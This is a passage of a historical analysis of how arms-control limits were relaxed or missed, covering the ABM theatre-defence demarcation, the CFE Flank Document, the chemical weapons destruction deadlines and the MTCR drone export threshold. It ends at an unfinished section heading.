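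In late 1993 the Clinton administration opened talks with Russia in the Standing Consultative Commission, the body the treaty had set up for such questions. It proposed that an interceptor would count as an ABM interceptor only if it had demonstrated, presumably in a test, that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 km per second.

Speed was a sensible stand-in for capability because a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its speed when the engines stop largely determines how far it goes. Ignoring air resistance and the Earth's rotation, the minimum speed *v* needed to cover a distance *d* is given by *v*² = 2*gRs*/(1 + *s*), where *s* = sin(*d*/2*R*), *R* is the Earth's radius and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. This gives about 3.5 km per second for 1,400 km, 5.2 for 3,500 km and 7.2 for 10,000 km. A faster missile also leaves a defence less time to react.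 Speed is easier to check than capability, too, because it can be measured in a test, while success in war would depend on radars, software, decoys and how many missiles arrived at once. The rules on missile exports would later use speed in a similar way to classify drones.

### Tested or inherent capability

Russia objected to the word "demonstrated". An interceptor that had never been tested against a strategic target might still be able to hit one, and Russia's planners had to consider what American defences could do in a war, regardless of the test record. Russia wanted to count systems with this untested capability as ABM systems. It also proposed limiting the interceptor's own speed to 3 km per second, because a faster interceptor can reach more distant targets and so defend a larger area. Finally, it wanted to restrict how many theatre defences each side deployed and where.

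The limit of 3 km per second would have allowed THAAD but ruled out two Navy options with interceptors that flew at 4 km per second or more. The United States briefly offered to accept the limit for land-based interceptors, then withdrew the offer after Republicans won control of Congress and objected to the talks. In 1995 it suggested applying different rules to interceptors above and below 3 km per second, instead of treating that speed as a limit. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin settled most of the remaining points at Helsinki in March 1997, and the parties signed the agreements on 26 September.

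| | Interceptors up to 3 km/s | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest target allowed in tests | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
| Longest-range target allowed in tests | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Does the system comply with the ABM Treaty? | Yes, automatically, if its tests stay within these figures | Each country judges its own system |
| Interceptors based in space | Treated as faster than 3 km/s | Banned |
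| Main US programmes affected | THAAD and four others | Navy Theater Wide |

The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997), which covers the faster interceptors, also contains a promise that theatre defences will not pose "a realistic threat" to another party's strategic nuclear force. Russia did not get the limits it wanted on numbers and locations, but received yearly declarations of plans, which either country could later change. At Helsinki both sides said they had no plans for theatre interceptors faster than 5.5 km per second on land or in the air, or 4.5 km per second at sea (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1997). The US Navy's interceptor reportedly flew at just under 4.5 km per second.

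Some critics argued that the line made little technical sense because an interceptor's performance falls off gradually as targets get faster. An interceptor that can reliably hit a missile travelling at 5 km per second, they said, will have some success at 7. They had a point, since a limit on test targets does not take away abilities that a weapon already has. But it does restrict what a country can prove about the weapon, and commanders may hesitate to rely on one that nobody has tested against the real threat.

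### Clarification or loosening

The Clinton administration called the agreements a clarification, and there was a good case for clarifying the treaty. The old range of 1,400 km no longer separated theatre missiles from strategic ones, but a target speed of 5 km per second did, because modern strategic missiles reach at least 7 km per second.

The agreements also changed what Article VI prohibited. It had banned both giving a system the ability to stop strategic missiles and testing it in an ABM mode. Under the new rule, a slower interceptor that complied with the testing ban was treated as complying with the capability ban too, so a country could lawfully build one with some ability to stop strategic missiles if it never tested that ability. The "realistic threat" principle had a similar effect. Critics noted that the treaty had forbidden giving even one interceptor the ability to stop one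 strategic missile, whereas the new principle seemed to forbid only deployments that could stop enough of them to matter.

The package also tightened the rules in part, by adding a new explicit ban on theatre interceptors in space, although administration officials argued that the treaty already covered them. They reasoned that any interceptor in space that could hit a theatre missile could hit a strategic one more easily, because the strategic missile spends longer outside the atmosphere. The officials were judging these interceptors by their inherent capability, which the same administration had refused to do for interceptors on land and at sea.

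The burden of compliance explains the timing better than new evidence does. The treaty had lacked these definitions since 1972, and the United States sought them when its own programmes came close to the limit. The resulting demarcation allowed all six of its main theatre programmes to continue. The United States would probably not have sought the change if those programmes had been well within the limit. The demarcation corrected the target figure and also loosened Article VI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration had acknowledged by 1996 that the agreement on slower interceptors would be a substantive change to the treaty.

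Unlike the 1985 reinterpretation, this loosening had the consent of Russia, the party it might harm. The text was public, and Russia received technical data and advance notice of tests in return.

### Why the line never took effect

The administration first hoped to get the change approved at home without a vote in the Senate, where a treaty amendment requires a two-thirds majority. It suggested that Congress had already approved the figures, because a defence act for 1996 had used 5 km per second and 3,500 km to define an ABM test. In a memorandum of November 1996, the Justice Department relied on Biden's condition, which allowed new interpretations by statute, to argue that the president could accept changes to a treaty in the same way. According to the Congressional Record, Biden read the passage out in the Senate the following year. In March 1997, the administration agreed to submit the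 demarcation to the Senate because it needed votes for an amendment to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

It then waited until April 2000 for Russia's parliament to approve START II, a treaty cutting strategic weapons. By then many Republican senators opposed the ABM Treaty itself. Some feared that the United States would deliberately weaken its theatre defences to avoid arguments with Russia, and others did not want to rescue a treaty that they hoped would lapse. Clinton left office without sending the agreements to the Senate, and they never entered into force. THAAD and the Navy programme continued under the United States' own reviews of whether they complied with the treaty.

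The demarcation could not have satisfied those who wanted to defend the whole country, because Article I forbade a nationwide defence however theatre missiles were defined. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty ended after the six months' notice that Article XV required.

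## Equipment limits on Europe's flanks: the CFE Treaty, 1990–2023

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) capped the non-nuclear weapons that armies could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals, with separate caps for the continent's northern and southern edges, known as the flanks. By 1995 Russia had far more armour on its flanks than the treaty allowed. It sought looser limits on tanks while American diplomats were asking it to accept looser limits on missile defence. The other parties to the CFE let Russia keep most of the excess, and in return it agreed to more inspections and to report more data.

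### Ceilings for two alliances and their flanks

The 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the treaty in Paris in November 1990. Each alliance could have 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, according to the text held by the Federation of American Scientists. The treaty took effect in July 1992, and the parties had 40 months, until November 1995, to destroy or convert the surplus. Inspectors visited bases to check what governments declared.

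Article V limited each alliance to 4,700 tanks, 5,900 armoured vehicles and 6,000 artillery pieces in active units on the flanks. NATO's flanks were Norway, Iceland, Greece and part of Turkey. The Warsaw Pact's were Romania, Bulgaria and four Soviet military districts, including Leningrad and the North Caucasus. The drafters calculated these limits by subtracting what Article IV allowed in the rest of Europe from each alliance's total. For tanks, the total was 20,000 and Article IV allowed 15,300, which left 4,700 for the flanks.

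The flank limits were mainly due to Norway and Turkey. Walter Slocombe, a US under secretary of defence, told the Senate that both countries feared Soviet units leaving central Europe would settle near their borders (testimony published with that of Davis, 1997, in *Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty Flank Document*).

### What the Soviet collapse did to the limits

In May 1992, five months after the Soviet Union dissolved, eight of its successor states met at Tashkent and divided its quotas. The Soviet Union could have kept 1,850 tanks and 1,800 armoured vehicles in active units on the flanks. Russia's share was 700 tanks, 580 armoured vehicles and 1,280 artillery pieces, and it could store a further 600 tanks, 800 armoured vehicles and 400 artillery pieces in the north. This equipment had to cover about a third of Russia's territory west of the Urals, an area more than five times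 the size of Germany. Russia and Ukraine were the only parties with limits on where they could put equipment inside their own borders.

Ukraine and Russia both soon wanted the flank limits relaxed. According to a US government history that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, Ukraine had to base 60 percent of its forces on 40 percent of its territory, and it would have had to build new bases in the north. Russia was bringing troops home from central Europe, and the North Caucasus had become its southern frontier. In June 1993 Russia's defence minister, Pavel Grachev, demanded that 400 tanks, 2,420 armoured vehicles and 820 artillery pieces be exempt from the limits, enough for another mechanised division.

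Russia's ambassador to the treaty talks argued that international law let a state suspend its obligations after "a radical change of circumstances". Russia had accepted its flank quota after the Soviet Union dissolved, which clearly weakened the argument. But the drafters had chosen the original figures for the Soviet Union, which faced two NATO neighbours, and by 1993 much of the Soviet flank belonged to countries other than Russia. NATO governments mostly refused to discuss changes while the reductions were still under way, and Turkey and Norway objected most strongly.

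On 10 December 1994 Russia attacked separatist forces in Chechnya, in the North Caucasus. Within a month it had sent in more than 40,000 soldiers and police, and by the spring its equipment there far exceeded the limits. Russia had been asking for a change for well over a year when the war began, but the war made it much harder to comply by November 1995.

In September 1995 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency put Russia's flank holdings at 3,000 tanks, 5,500 armoured vehicles and 3,000 artillery pieces, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Alter Treaty to Save It*. Russia's own figures for 1 January 1996, six weeks after the deadline, were lower: 1,897 tanks, 4,397 armoured vehicles and 2,422 artillery pieces. Even by its own count, Russia had more than three times as many armoured vehicles, including those in storage, as its quota allowed.

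Russia had otherwise done most of what the treaty required. It had destroyed or converted more than 11,000 pieces of equipment, about a fifth of the total for all parties, and substantially met its overall ceilings on time.

### The Flank Document

On the deadline, 17 November 1995, the 30 parties named the states that had not met their obligations, including Russia, and endorsed the outline of a deal based on a NATO proposal from September. They completed the deal on 31 May 1996 at a review conference in Vienna.

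The agreement, known as the Flank Document, removed Ukraine's Odessa region and several Russian areas from the flank zone. The Russian areas were the regions of Pskov, Volgograd and Astrakhan, the eastern part of Rostov, and a repair depot at Kushchevskaya with a narrow corridor leading to it. The old flank limits would apply to the rest of the zone. A second set of ceilings covered Russia's whole original flank zone, including the removed areas, according to the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Final Document of the First Conference to Review the Operation* (1996).

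| Russia's limits and holdings, active and stored | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old limit, original zone | 1,300 | 1,380 | 1,680 |
| Reported holdings, original zone, 1 January 1996 | 1,897 | 4,397 | 2,422 |
| Ceiling from 31 May 1996, original zone | 1,897 | 4,397 | 2,422 |
| Ceiling from 31 May 1999, original zone | 1,800 | 3,700 | 2,400 |
| Limit from 31 May 1999, redrawn zone | 1,300 | 1,380 | 1,680 |

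The first ceiling froze Russia's holdings at their existing level. By 1999 Russia would have to remove 97 tanks, 697 armoured vehicles and 22 artillery pieces from the original zone, and keep enough of the rest in the areas no longer counted as flank to meet the limits on the smaller flank zone. American officials told the Senate that the document left the treaty's flank limits unchanged. The numbers had not changed, but Russia could now have 3,700 armoured vehicles on territory where the old limit was 1,380.

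Russia could keep no more than 600 of these vehicles in Pskov, 552 each in Volgograd and Astrakhan, and 310 in eastern Rostov. Together with the 1,380 in the redrawn zone, these limits add up to 3,394, so Russia could not reach its ceiling of 3,700 in those places alone. It could keep others at Kushchevskaya. It could also try to increase its allowance in the flank zone through the treaty's rules on temporary deployments or by obtaining quotas from its neighbours. The document gave it the right to use both methods "to the maximum extent possible", through free negotiations.

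Under one clause, a party within its limits on 1 January 1996 gained no right to exceed them, so only parties that had missed the deadline could use the extra three years.

Russia obtained another extension at the same conference. In 1991 the Soviet Union had promised to destroy or convert 14,500 pieces of equipment east of the Urals, outside the treaty's area, by the end of 1995. Six weeks before the deadline, a Russian general asked for more time because of the expense, and said that weather and neglect had already made the equipment useless. The other parties accepted a new deadline of 2000. Russia offered to display weather-damaged vehicles with their hatches and engine covers open so that visiting experts could see their condition.

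### More inspections for higher ceilings

In return, Russia agreed to accept up to ten extra inspections a year in the areas leaving the flank zone and at sites with equipment it had promised to remove. It also agreed to report its holdings in the original zone every six months rather than yearly, and those at Kushchevskaya every three months. Ukraine accepted one extra inspection a year in Odessa and agreed to report smaller changes in its forces there. The parties exchanged looser limits for more information, as Anthropic later did when it replaced a commitment to pause with more reporting.

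The inspecting country had to pay for the extra inspections, and there could be no more of them in a year than ordinary inspections at the same sites. A state that wanted to inspect a base in Pskov twice in a year, for instance, had to use part of Russia's ordinary inspection quota for one of the visits.

The terms took effect in an order that favoured the other parties. The freeze, inspections and new reporting began provisionally at once, but the new map had to wait until all 30 governments had approved the document. In the meantime, the United States maintained that Russia was still in breach of the flank limits, according to the U.S. Senate's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997). Russia therefore had to open its bases to inspection before the new rules could bring it into compliance.

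### The case for the deal and the case against it

The best argument for the deal was that the alternatives were worse. Russian officers had at times threatened to urge withdrawal from the treaty unless they were allowed more equipment on the flanks. Diplomats also worried that insisting on the old limits would alienate Russian voters before the parliamentary elections of December 1995. By 1997 the treaty had led to nearly 3,000 inspections and the destruction of more than 53,000 pieces of equipment, and Slocombe told the Senate that losing the treaty would undermine European security.

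NATO had also refused Russia's larger demands, which were first to remove or suspend the flank limits and then to create an "exclusion zone" in the southern part of the North Caucasus where the treaty would not apply. The final document kept the principle that the treaty could limit where a state placed weapons on its own land. Ukraine's support made Russia's request harder to dismiss as cover for the Chechen war, and NATO governments accepted that Russia's low quota for armoured vehicles was a legitimate problem.

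Still, the ceilings followed Russia's holdings closely, and there is little sign that anyone had independently worked out how many armoured vehicles the region needed. The document appears to have corrected the map and greatly loosened the numerical limits. It also rewarded a breach by giving a new deadline to a government that had not moved its forces by November 1995, while offering nothing comparable to one that had.

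Russia's neighbours bore much of the risk. In early 1996 Russia had about 360 tanks, 750 armoured vehicles and 430 artillery pieces in Armenia, Georgia and Moldova, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook (SIPRI 1997). Some of these forces lacked the host government's full consent, and the clauses on temporary deployments and quotas seemed to encourage more Russian pressure. Ukraine, Moldova, Georgia and Azerbaijan attached statements of concern to the conference's final document. To win over Azerbaijan, the conference chairman declared that neither clause would apply to it.

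The Baltic states had no vote, because they had chosen in 1991 to stay outside the treaty. The agreement raised the ceiling for armoured vehicles in Pskov, next to Estonia and Latvia, from 180 to 600, apparently without consultation. Latvia's foreign minister, Valdis Birkavs, said the Baltic states had been "to some extent sacrificed for the benefit of general interests", but he thought losing the treaty would leave them worse off.

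### The Senate's conditions

Only about a dozen governments had approved the document by the original deadline of December 1996, and the parties moved the date to 15 May 1997. American senators suspected that the Clinton administration had made the concession to soften Russia's opposition to NATO's expansion. According to Walkling's *CFE 'Flank' Accord Enters into Force; Senate Warns Russia on Deployments*, Joseph Biden asked officials at a hearing in April, "did you sell out the Caucasus in order to get Poland in?"

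The Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended approval with 14 conditions (printed in the Congressional Record). Before the United States could ratify, the president had to certify that it and 15 NATO allies had jointly affirmed that the Flank Document gave no country the right to station or temporarily deploy weapons in another without its "freely expressed consent". The same applied to any transfer of quotas. In talks with Russia, American diplomats had to protect the right of Moldova, Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Georgia to refuse. Other conditions required yearly reports on compliance and on the withdrawal of Russian forces, and required any further significant change to the flank map to be submitted to the Senate.

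The Senate approved the Flank Document on 14 May by 100 votes to none. Clinton certified in his *Message to the Congress on Conditions to the Flank Document* (1997) that the allies had made the joint statement. He complained separately that several of the conditions purported to direct how he used his powers.

The conditions helped settle the document's meaning. According to a report at the time by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, Moldova's foreign ministry told its parliament that the conditions met the country's concerns. Moldova approved the document on the last day, with a reservation that its neutrality ruled out foreign troops. But the conditions bound only the American president, and the Senate's resolution found that Russian-controlled forces were already in other countries without their full agreement.

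### Adaptation, suspension and withdrawal

The Flank Document took effect on 15 May 1997. Another war in Chechnya began in 1999, and Russia again exceeded the flank limits. That November, at a summit in Istanbul, the parties signed an adapted treaty that replaced the two alliances' ceilings with limits for each country. According to the Jamestown Foundation, most parties insisted on keeping separate flank limits, which annoyed Russia.

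The adapted treaty never entered into force. NATO members would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at Istanbul, and Russia denied the two matters were linked. In December 2007 Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty, which ended inspections on its territory. NATO members kept applying the treaty but stopped giving Russia data on their forces in 2011. Russia completed its withdrawal on 7 November 2023, during its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the NATO members that belonged to the treaty announced they would suspend it for as long as necessary.

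The 1996 concession secured the freeze and the extra inspections, which began before Russia received the new map. It probably also helped keep Russia in the treaty until 2007, but how much is uncertain, because the threats to leave came mainly from the military, while the government's official position was that it would carry out every part of the treaty except the flank limits.

The concession is much harder to blame for the suspension eleven years later, because by then the dispute was about NATO's expansion, the unratified treaty and Russian troops abroad. *From Capitol Hill to Istanbul* (Kühn 2009) traces the deadlock to decisions in Washington as well as at the Istanbul summit. In 1997 the Senate demanded that Russian forces leave countries that had not agreed to host them, which resembles the condition on which the adapted treaty later stalled. The safeguards attached to the concession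 may therefore have contributed more to the deadlock than the higher ceilings did.

The record also does not show whether Russia learned in 1996 that it could get a limit raised by breaking it. Its conduct in 1999 is consistent with that, but it had also exceeded the limits during the first Chechen war, before anyone had offered it a concession.

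## Missed deadlines for destroying chemical weapons, 1997–2023

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, bans a whole class of weapons and requires every party that owns any to destroy them by a fixed date. The United States and Russia held over 95 percent of the world's declared stocks, and both missed the deadline. The other parties did not penalise them or rewrite the limit the way the Flank Document had for Russia's armour. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023.

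### A schedule with a last possible date

Article I of the Convention requires members to destroy chemical weapons but sets no deadline. The deadlines are in Article IV and in an annex, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The schedule for Category 1, which covers the most dangerous agents, such as sarin, VX and mustard, had four steps.

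| Deadline | Minimum share of Category 1 weapons destroyed |
|---|---|
| April 2000 | 1 percent |
| April 2002 | 20 percent |
| April 2004 | 45 percent |
| April 2007 | 100 percent |

Each state could choose how to destroy its weapons, as long as the destruction was essentially irreversible. But it could not dump them in water, bury them or burn them in open pits, which ruled out the cheapest options.

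The Convention also created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague. All the parties sit in its Conference, 41 of them form its Executive Council, and its Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors. The inspectors inventory each declared stockpile. They are on site whenever a destruction plant is running, and they check the type and quantity of weapons it destroys.

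A state that expected to miss one of the first three deadlines could ask the Council to recommend an extension to the Conference. It had to apply at least 180 days before the deadline, giving its reasons and a plan for meeting the next target, which stayed in force. To extend the final deadline, a state had to apply by April 2006, and the Conference again decided on the Council's recommendation. The extension could be no longer than necessary, and the Council attached conditions, including any extra verification. The state then had to report on its progress at least every 90 days. The new deadline could not be later than 29 April 2012, 15 years after the Convention took effect.

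These rules were stricter than the escalator clause of 1930, under which each navy judged its own need, because a possessor could not extend its own deadline. But it did not have to show that the cause of the delay was outside its control.

### Why destruction became so expensive

In 1985 the US Army estimated that destroying the American stockpile would cost $1.7 billion and take until 1994. By March 1997 the estimate was $12.4 billion and the planned finish was 2004, according to *Chemical Weapons and Materiel* (Hinton 1997), testimony to a House subcommittee from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The Army had by then built two of nine planned plants and destroyed 4 percent of the stock.

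Much of the delay came from a dispute over how to destroy the weapons. The Army planned to burn them where it stored them, and nearby residents feared what the incinerators would release. State regulators added environmental requirements and changed the scope of health studies already under way. The Army also had to help surrounding communities prepare for an accident, and the estimated cost of that work rose from $114 million to just over $1 billion.

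Congress was responsible for some of the delay. It had ordered the Army to destroy the stockpile, but in 1996 it barred spending on building plants at Blue Grass in Kentucky and Pueblo in Colorado until 180 days after the Pentagon reported on alternatives to incineration. These two sites were the last to finish, in 2023.

By October 2003 the programme's estimated cost had passed $25 billion, with about three-quarters of the stock still to destroy. GAO expected the figure to rise substantially if the delays continued.

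Russia declared 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, against 27,771 for the United States, and had less money to destroy them. By September 2003 it had one working plant and had destroyed 1.1 percent of its stock. According to GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004), foreign donors had by then obligated about $585 million for the work, while Russia had spent about $95 million. The United States was paying for a plant at Shchuch'ye to destroy nerve agent, but construction began 11 years after the two governments first agreed to build it. In 2002 the leaders of the Group of Eight, a forum of large economies that included Russia, had promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years for a programme that included destroying chemical weapons.

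GAO projected in 2004 that the United States would finish destroying its chemical weapons in 2014 and Russia in 2027. The State and Defense Departments objected that the Russian estimate ignored the possibility of building more plants. They were right about Russia, which finished in 2017, ten years earlier than projected. The United States finished in 2023, nine years later than projected.

### Extensions until none were left

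Russia missed the first deadline, which required it to destroy 1 percent of its stockpile by April 2000. The following month, the Conference granted it an extension that in effect merged this target with the next one, 20 percent by April 2002 (Brugger 2000, *CWC Conference Meets, Extends Deadline for Russia*). Russia reached 1 percent in April 2003, a year after the 20 percent deadline. The United States met the early targets but not the 45 percent due in April 2004, for which it obtained an extension to December 2007.

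In December 2006 the Conference extended the final deadline for both countries to 29 April 2012, the latest date the Convention allowed. According to Asada's *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), the United States had already said in its request that it did not expect to meet this date, and suggested that the Council consider what to do closer to the time. The parties therefore had more than five years' warning that the last extension would probably not be enough.

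Countries with smaller stockpiles did much better. South Korea and India, each with an estimated 2,000 tons, received shorter extensions and met them, finishing in July 2008 and March 2009 respectively. Albania had only 16 tons and never asked for an extension. Two days before its April 2007 deadline, it told the Council that it would be late, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out. It finished that July.

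Nobody seems to have planned for a delay beyond 2012. Asada, who took part in the final stage of the treaty negotiations, recalls no discussion of a procedure for states that failed to comply. He suggests that the negotiators may have thought the extension rules already covered a missed date.

The head of the OPCW, Ahmet Üzümcü, told the Conference in 2011 that the negotiators had not anticipated the reasons for the delay. This is only partly convincing. According to Hinton's testimony, GAO had warned in 1991 that the American programme would probably cost more and take longer, and the negotiations continued into 1992.

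### The decision of December 2011

The parties could have tried to change the Convention. Under a simplified procedure, a change that the Council recommended took effect if no party objected, but a single objection sent the matter to the Conference. In 2010 the Conference had also insisted that nothing should lead to "the rewriting of or reinterpreting of" the Convention's provisions. The Conference could suspend a party's rights as a penalty. According to Asada, however, that power applied when a state had failed to correct a problem in time after the Council asked it to, and the Council had made no such request.

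The Conference relied instead on its general powers to oversee the Convention and promote its aims. Its decision, the OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), set out what would happen if Üzümcü reported after 29 April that Libya, Russia or the United States had not finished. It did not amend the Convention or grant another extension.

A state that missed the deadline had to complete the work "in the shortest time possible", under the same inspections as before. It also had to keep paying for both the destruction and its verification, so it would pay for inspections for longer. At the Council's first meeting after the deadline, it had to present a plan with a completion date and how much each plant would destroy each year.

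The state then had to report on its progress at every regular Council session and to the Conference once a year. Üzümcü would submit his own reports, based on what the inspectors had seen, so the other parties could check the state's account. The three states also had to invite him and a Council delegation to visit. The delegation would go to the United States and Russia in alternate years, and to Libya every second year. The visits were to include destruction plants and, if possible, meetings with legislators, who in the United States controlled the funding.

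The decision attributed the expected delay to reasons "unrelated to the commitment" of the three states and did not call them non-compliant. The Conference did not set a new date. Each possessor would choose its own, and the Council would "consider and note" the plan, which is weaker than approving it. The official deadline remained 29 April 2012, and a state that missed it was still late, but the arrangement loosened the schedule in practice because possessors faced no stated penalty for missing the dates they had set themselves.

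The April 2012 deadline also applied to chemical weapons that Japan had abandoned in China, and the two countries missed it too. In this case the Council endorsed a plan they had prepared jointly, so China, where the weapons were located, had a say in the new timetable.

### Iran's objection

The Council approved the draft by 39 votes to 1, and the Conference adopted it on 1 December by 101 votes to 1, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Sixteenth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2011). Iran cast the only vote against it both times.

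Iran wanted the Conference to recognise the situation as non-compliance and report it to the United Nations. It also asked for a very short time limit and a special conference to review progress. Its ambassador, Kazem Gharib Abadi, called the American delay "a clear-cut case of non-compliance" but did not mention Russia, which had far more left to destroy. In *U.S. Exercises the Right of Reply to Iran*, Mikulak (2011) replied for the United States that destroying weapons late was different from secretly keeping them. He said that about 10 percent of the American stock would remain at the deadline, all of it under OPCW verification.

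Sergey Batsanov, a former Soviet and Russian negotiator of the Convention, thought Iran's vote had more to do with the dispute over its nuclear programme. He said in the Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC’s 2012 Deadline* that the parties wanted to show they had noticed the delay, but had little desire to punish Moscow and Washington.

Whatever its motives, Iran had a reasonable point. The Convention ruled out any deadline after April 2012, and a missed date is normally a breach. Asada doubts that Article IV's requirement to give the highest priority to safety and the environment could override the deadline, and the United States did not rely on that argument. Iran's proposed remedy, another short deadline, was less persuasive. It would probably have led to another breach, since the plan that the United States submitted a few months later ran until 2023.

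Other states shared Iran's unease. In 2013 the non-aligned states and China expressed "serious concern" that the deadline had passed, although most of them had accepted the decision.

### How the two programmes ended

| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 stock declared | 40,000 tonnes | 27,771 tonnes |
| Destroyed by September 2003 | 1.1 percent | 24 percent |
| Destroyed by the end of 2011 | 60 percent | 90 percent |
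| Completion date declared in 2012 | December 2015 | September 2023 |
| Actual completion | 2017 | July 2023 |

These percentages imply that at the end of 2011 Russia had about 16,000 tonnes left and the United States about 2,800. Russia destroyed its larger remainder in less than six years, but finished more than a year after the date it had declared. The United States took over eleven years and finished two months early. It had allowed itself so much time that finishing early is little evidence that it worked "in the shortest time possible". Most of the delay at Blue Grass and Pueblo had occurred long before the 2011 decision.

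### Continuing inspection or willing owners

One explanation for this outcome is that states that missed the April 2012 deadline still had to destroy all their remaining weapons under inspection, and gained no right to keep or use them. That made the delay tolerable to other governments. Without inspections, those governments would have had to rely on trust to apply Mikulak's distinction between late destruction and secret retention.

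But the two main owners, the United States and Russia, may have wanted to get rid of the weapons anyway. Congress ordered the destruction of the American stockpile in 1985, eight years before governments signed the Convention. GAO's *Arms Control* (1994) describes separate agreements in which the two countries undertook to destroy their stockpiles. Most governments attributed the delays to technical and economic problems, not political reluctance.

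The history of the American programme supports this second explanation. Congress had set its own deadline of December 2004. Most of the stock still existed on that date, and the Army kept destroying weapons afterwards. Because the duty to destroy them had already outlasted a deadline in domestic law, the American record can't show that the Convention kept the programme going. The Convention may have helped officials defend the budget, but the United States would probably have finished without it, perhaps later.

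Russia is a harder case. Its low spending before 2003 could reflect poverty or indifference, and a government with no interest in keeping the weapons might still have left them in storage for decades. Foreign money made destruction much cheaper for Russia, and the Convention gave donors a schedule and inspectors who could confirm the results. But the donors also paid because they feared that someone would steal the weapons.

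Neither country openly tried to keep its declared stock, so the 2011 arrangement was never tested on a country unwilling to give up its weapons. The closest case is Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi's government joined the Convention in 2004 but declared only some of its chemical weapons. In November 2011, after his fall, the new government declared more material at two previously undisclosed sites. Until then, routine inspections had covered only what Gaddafi's government declared.

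## Drones and the missile export threshold since 1987

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal arrangement in which 35 governments agree to follow the same guidelines when they license exports of missiles and drones. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, it has no inspectors, governing council or final deadline. Its main threshold is the ability to carry 500 kg at least 300 km. The United States tried from 2017 to have the rule relaxed for slower drones. When the other members did not all agree, the United States changed how it applied the rule to its own exports, without changing the text.

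### An export rule without treaty force

Seven countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. In 1992 its members extended it to missiles for chemical and biological weapons. Russia and Turkey are members. China is not a member but agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025).

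The regime has no secretariat and makes no licensing decisions. Each government applies the guidelines through its own laws and tells the others which exports it has refused. Members can change the guidelines only by consensus, so any one of them can block an amendment.

Category I covers the most sensitive items, including complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can deliver a payload of at least 500 kg to a range of at least 300 km. The MTCR guidelines set "a strong presumption to deny" these exports, whatever their purpose. A government may approve one only on "rare occasions", and the buyer must first give binding assurances that cover its use of the item and rule out transfers without consent. The guidelines prohibit exports of Category I production facilities altogether. Category II covers less sensitive items, including drones that can fly 300 km with a smaller payload, and gives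 governments more freedom to approve sales. Aircraft with a pilot on board are exempt, whatever their payload.

The guidelines also leave the decision on each export to "the sole and sovereign judgement of the Government" concerned. Each member therefore decides for itself whether a Category I sale is one of the rare occasions on which the guidelines allow it.

### Trading payload for range

An aircraft can usually carry more if it takes less fuel, so a maker's brochure is not enough to determine a drone's category. The MTCR (2017) handbook, which the US government wrote to help officials apply the rules, tells them to account for this trade-off.

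Suppose a company advertises a propeller drone that carries 400 kg over 1,000 km. It weighs 1,400 kg empty and can take off at no more than 2,000 kg, which leaves 200 kg for fuel. The range of such an aircraft is roughly *R* = *K* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁), where *m*₀ is its mass at take-off, *m*₁ is its mass when the fuel has run out, and *K* depends on its engine and aerodynamics. The advertised figures give a *K* of about 9,490 km. If the operator replaces 100 kg of fuel with cargo, *m*₁ rises from 1,800 to 1,900 kg and the range falls to about 490 km. If its airframe can hold the extra load, the drone can therefore carry 500 kg well beyond 300 km, which puts it in Category I.

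The definitions prevent some other ways of avoiding the limit. Range means the one-way distance on full tanks, at the most fuel-efficient speed and height, without wind. A drone whose radio link keeps it within 200 km of its base may therefore have a range of more than 300 km. For drones, payload includes cameras and other mission equipment as well as weapons. The handbook applies the same reasoning to rockets, because one that can put only a small satellite into orbit might be able to carry more than 500 kg a distance of 300 km.

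This makes Category I a capability-based trigger, similar to the inherent-capability standard that the United States had refused to accept for most interceptors in its missile defence talks with Russia.

### Lost sales and their causes

The regime's list names target drones and reconnaissance drones alongside cruise missiles, so the rule covered drones deliberately. But the large surveillance and attack drones that later crossed the threshold were different from the missiles that worried governments in 1987. They land and fly again, and they need to carry a lot because they stay up so long with heavy sensors or weapons. The handbook describes some that stay in the air for 24 to 48 hours and weigh up to 12,500 kg at take-off.

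American manufacturers complained that the rule was driving customers to China. Defense News (2017) reported that China had sold its Wing Loong drone to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both close partners of the United States. The Emirates could buy only unarmed versions of American drones, even though they regularly bought more advanced American weapons, such as fighter jets.

Defense News named the customers but gave no prices or quantities. It also compared the Wing Loong to the American Predator, which is smaller than its replacement, the Reaper, so it is unclear whether all the lost sales would have involved Category I drones. Some of the obstacles were in American regulations that the president could change without consulting other countries. Saudi Arabia's 2025 request to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers is a better indication of the money at stake.

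The competition comes from members of the regime as well as from China, which is outside it. American officials and analysts regularly name Turkey, a member, as a leading rival. Members can sell armed drones below the Category I threshold without facing the presumption of denial.

### Three years without consensus

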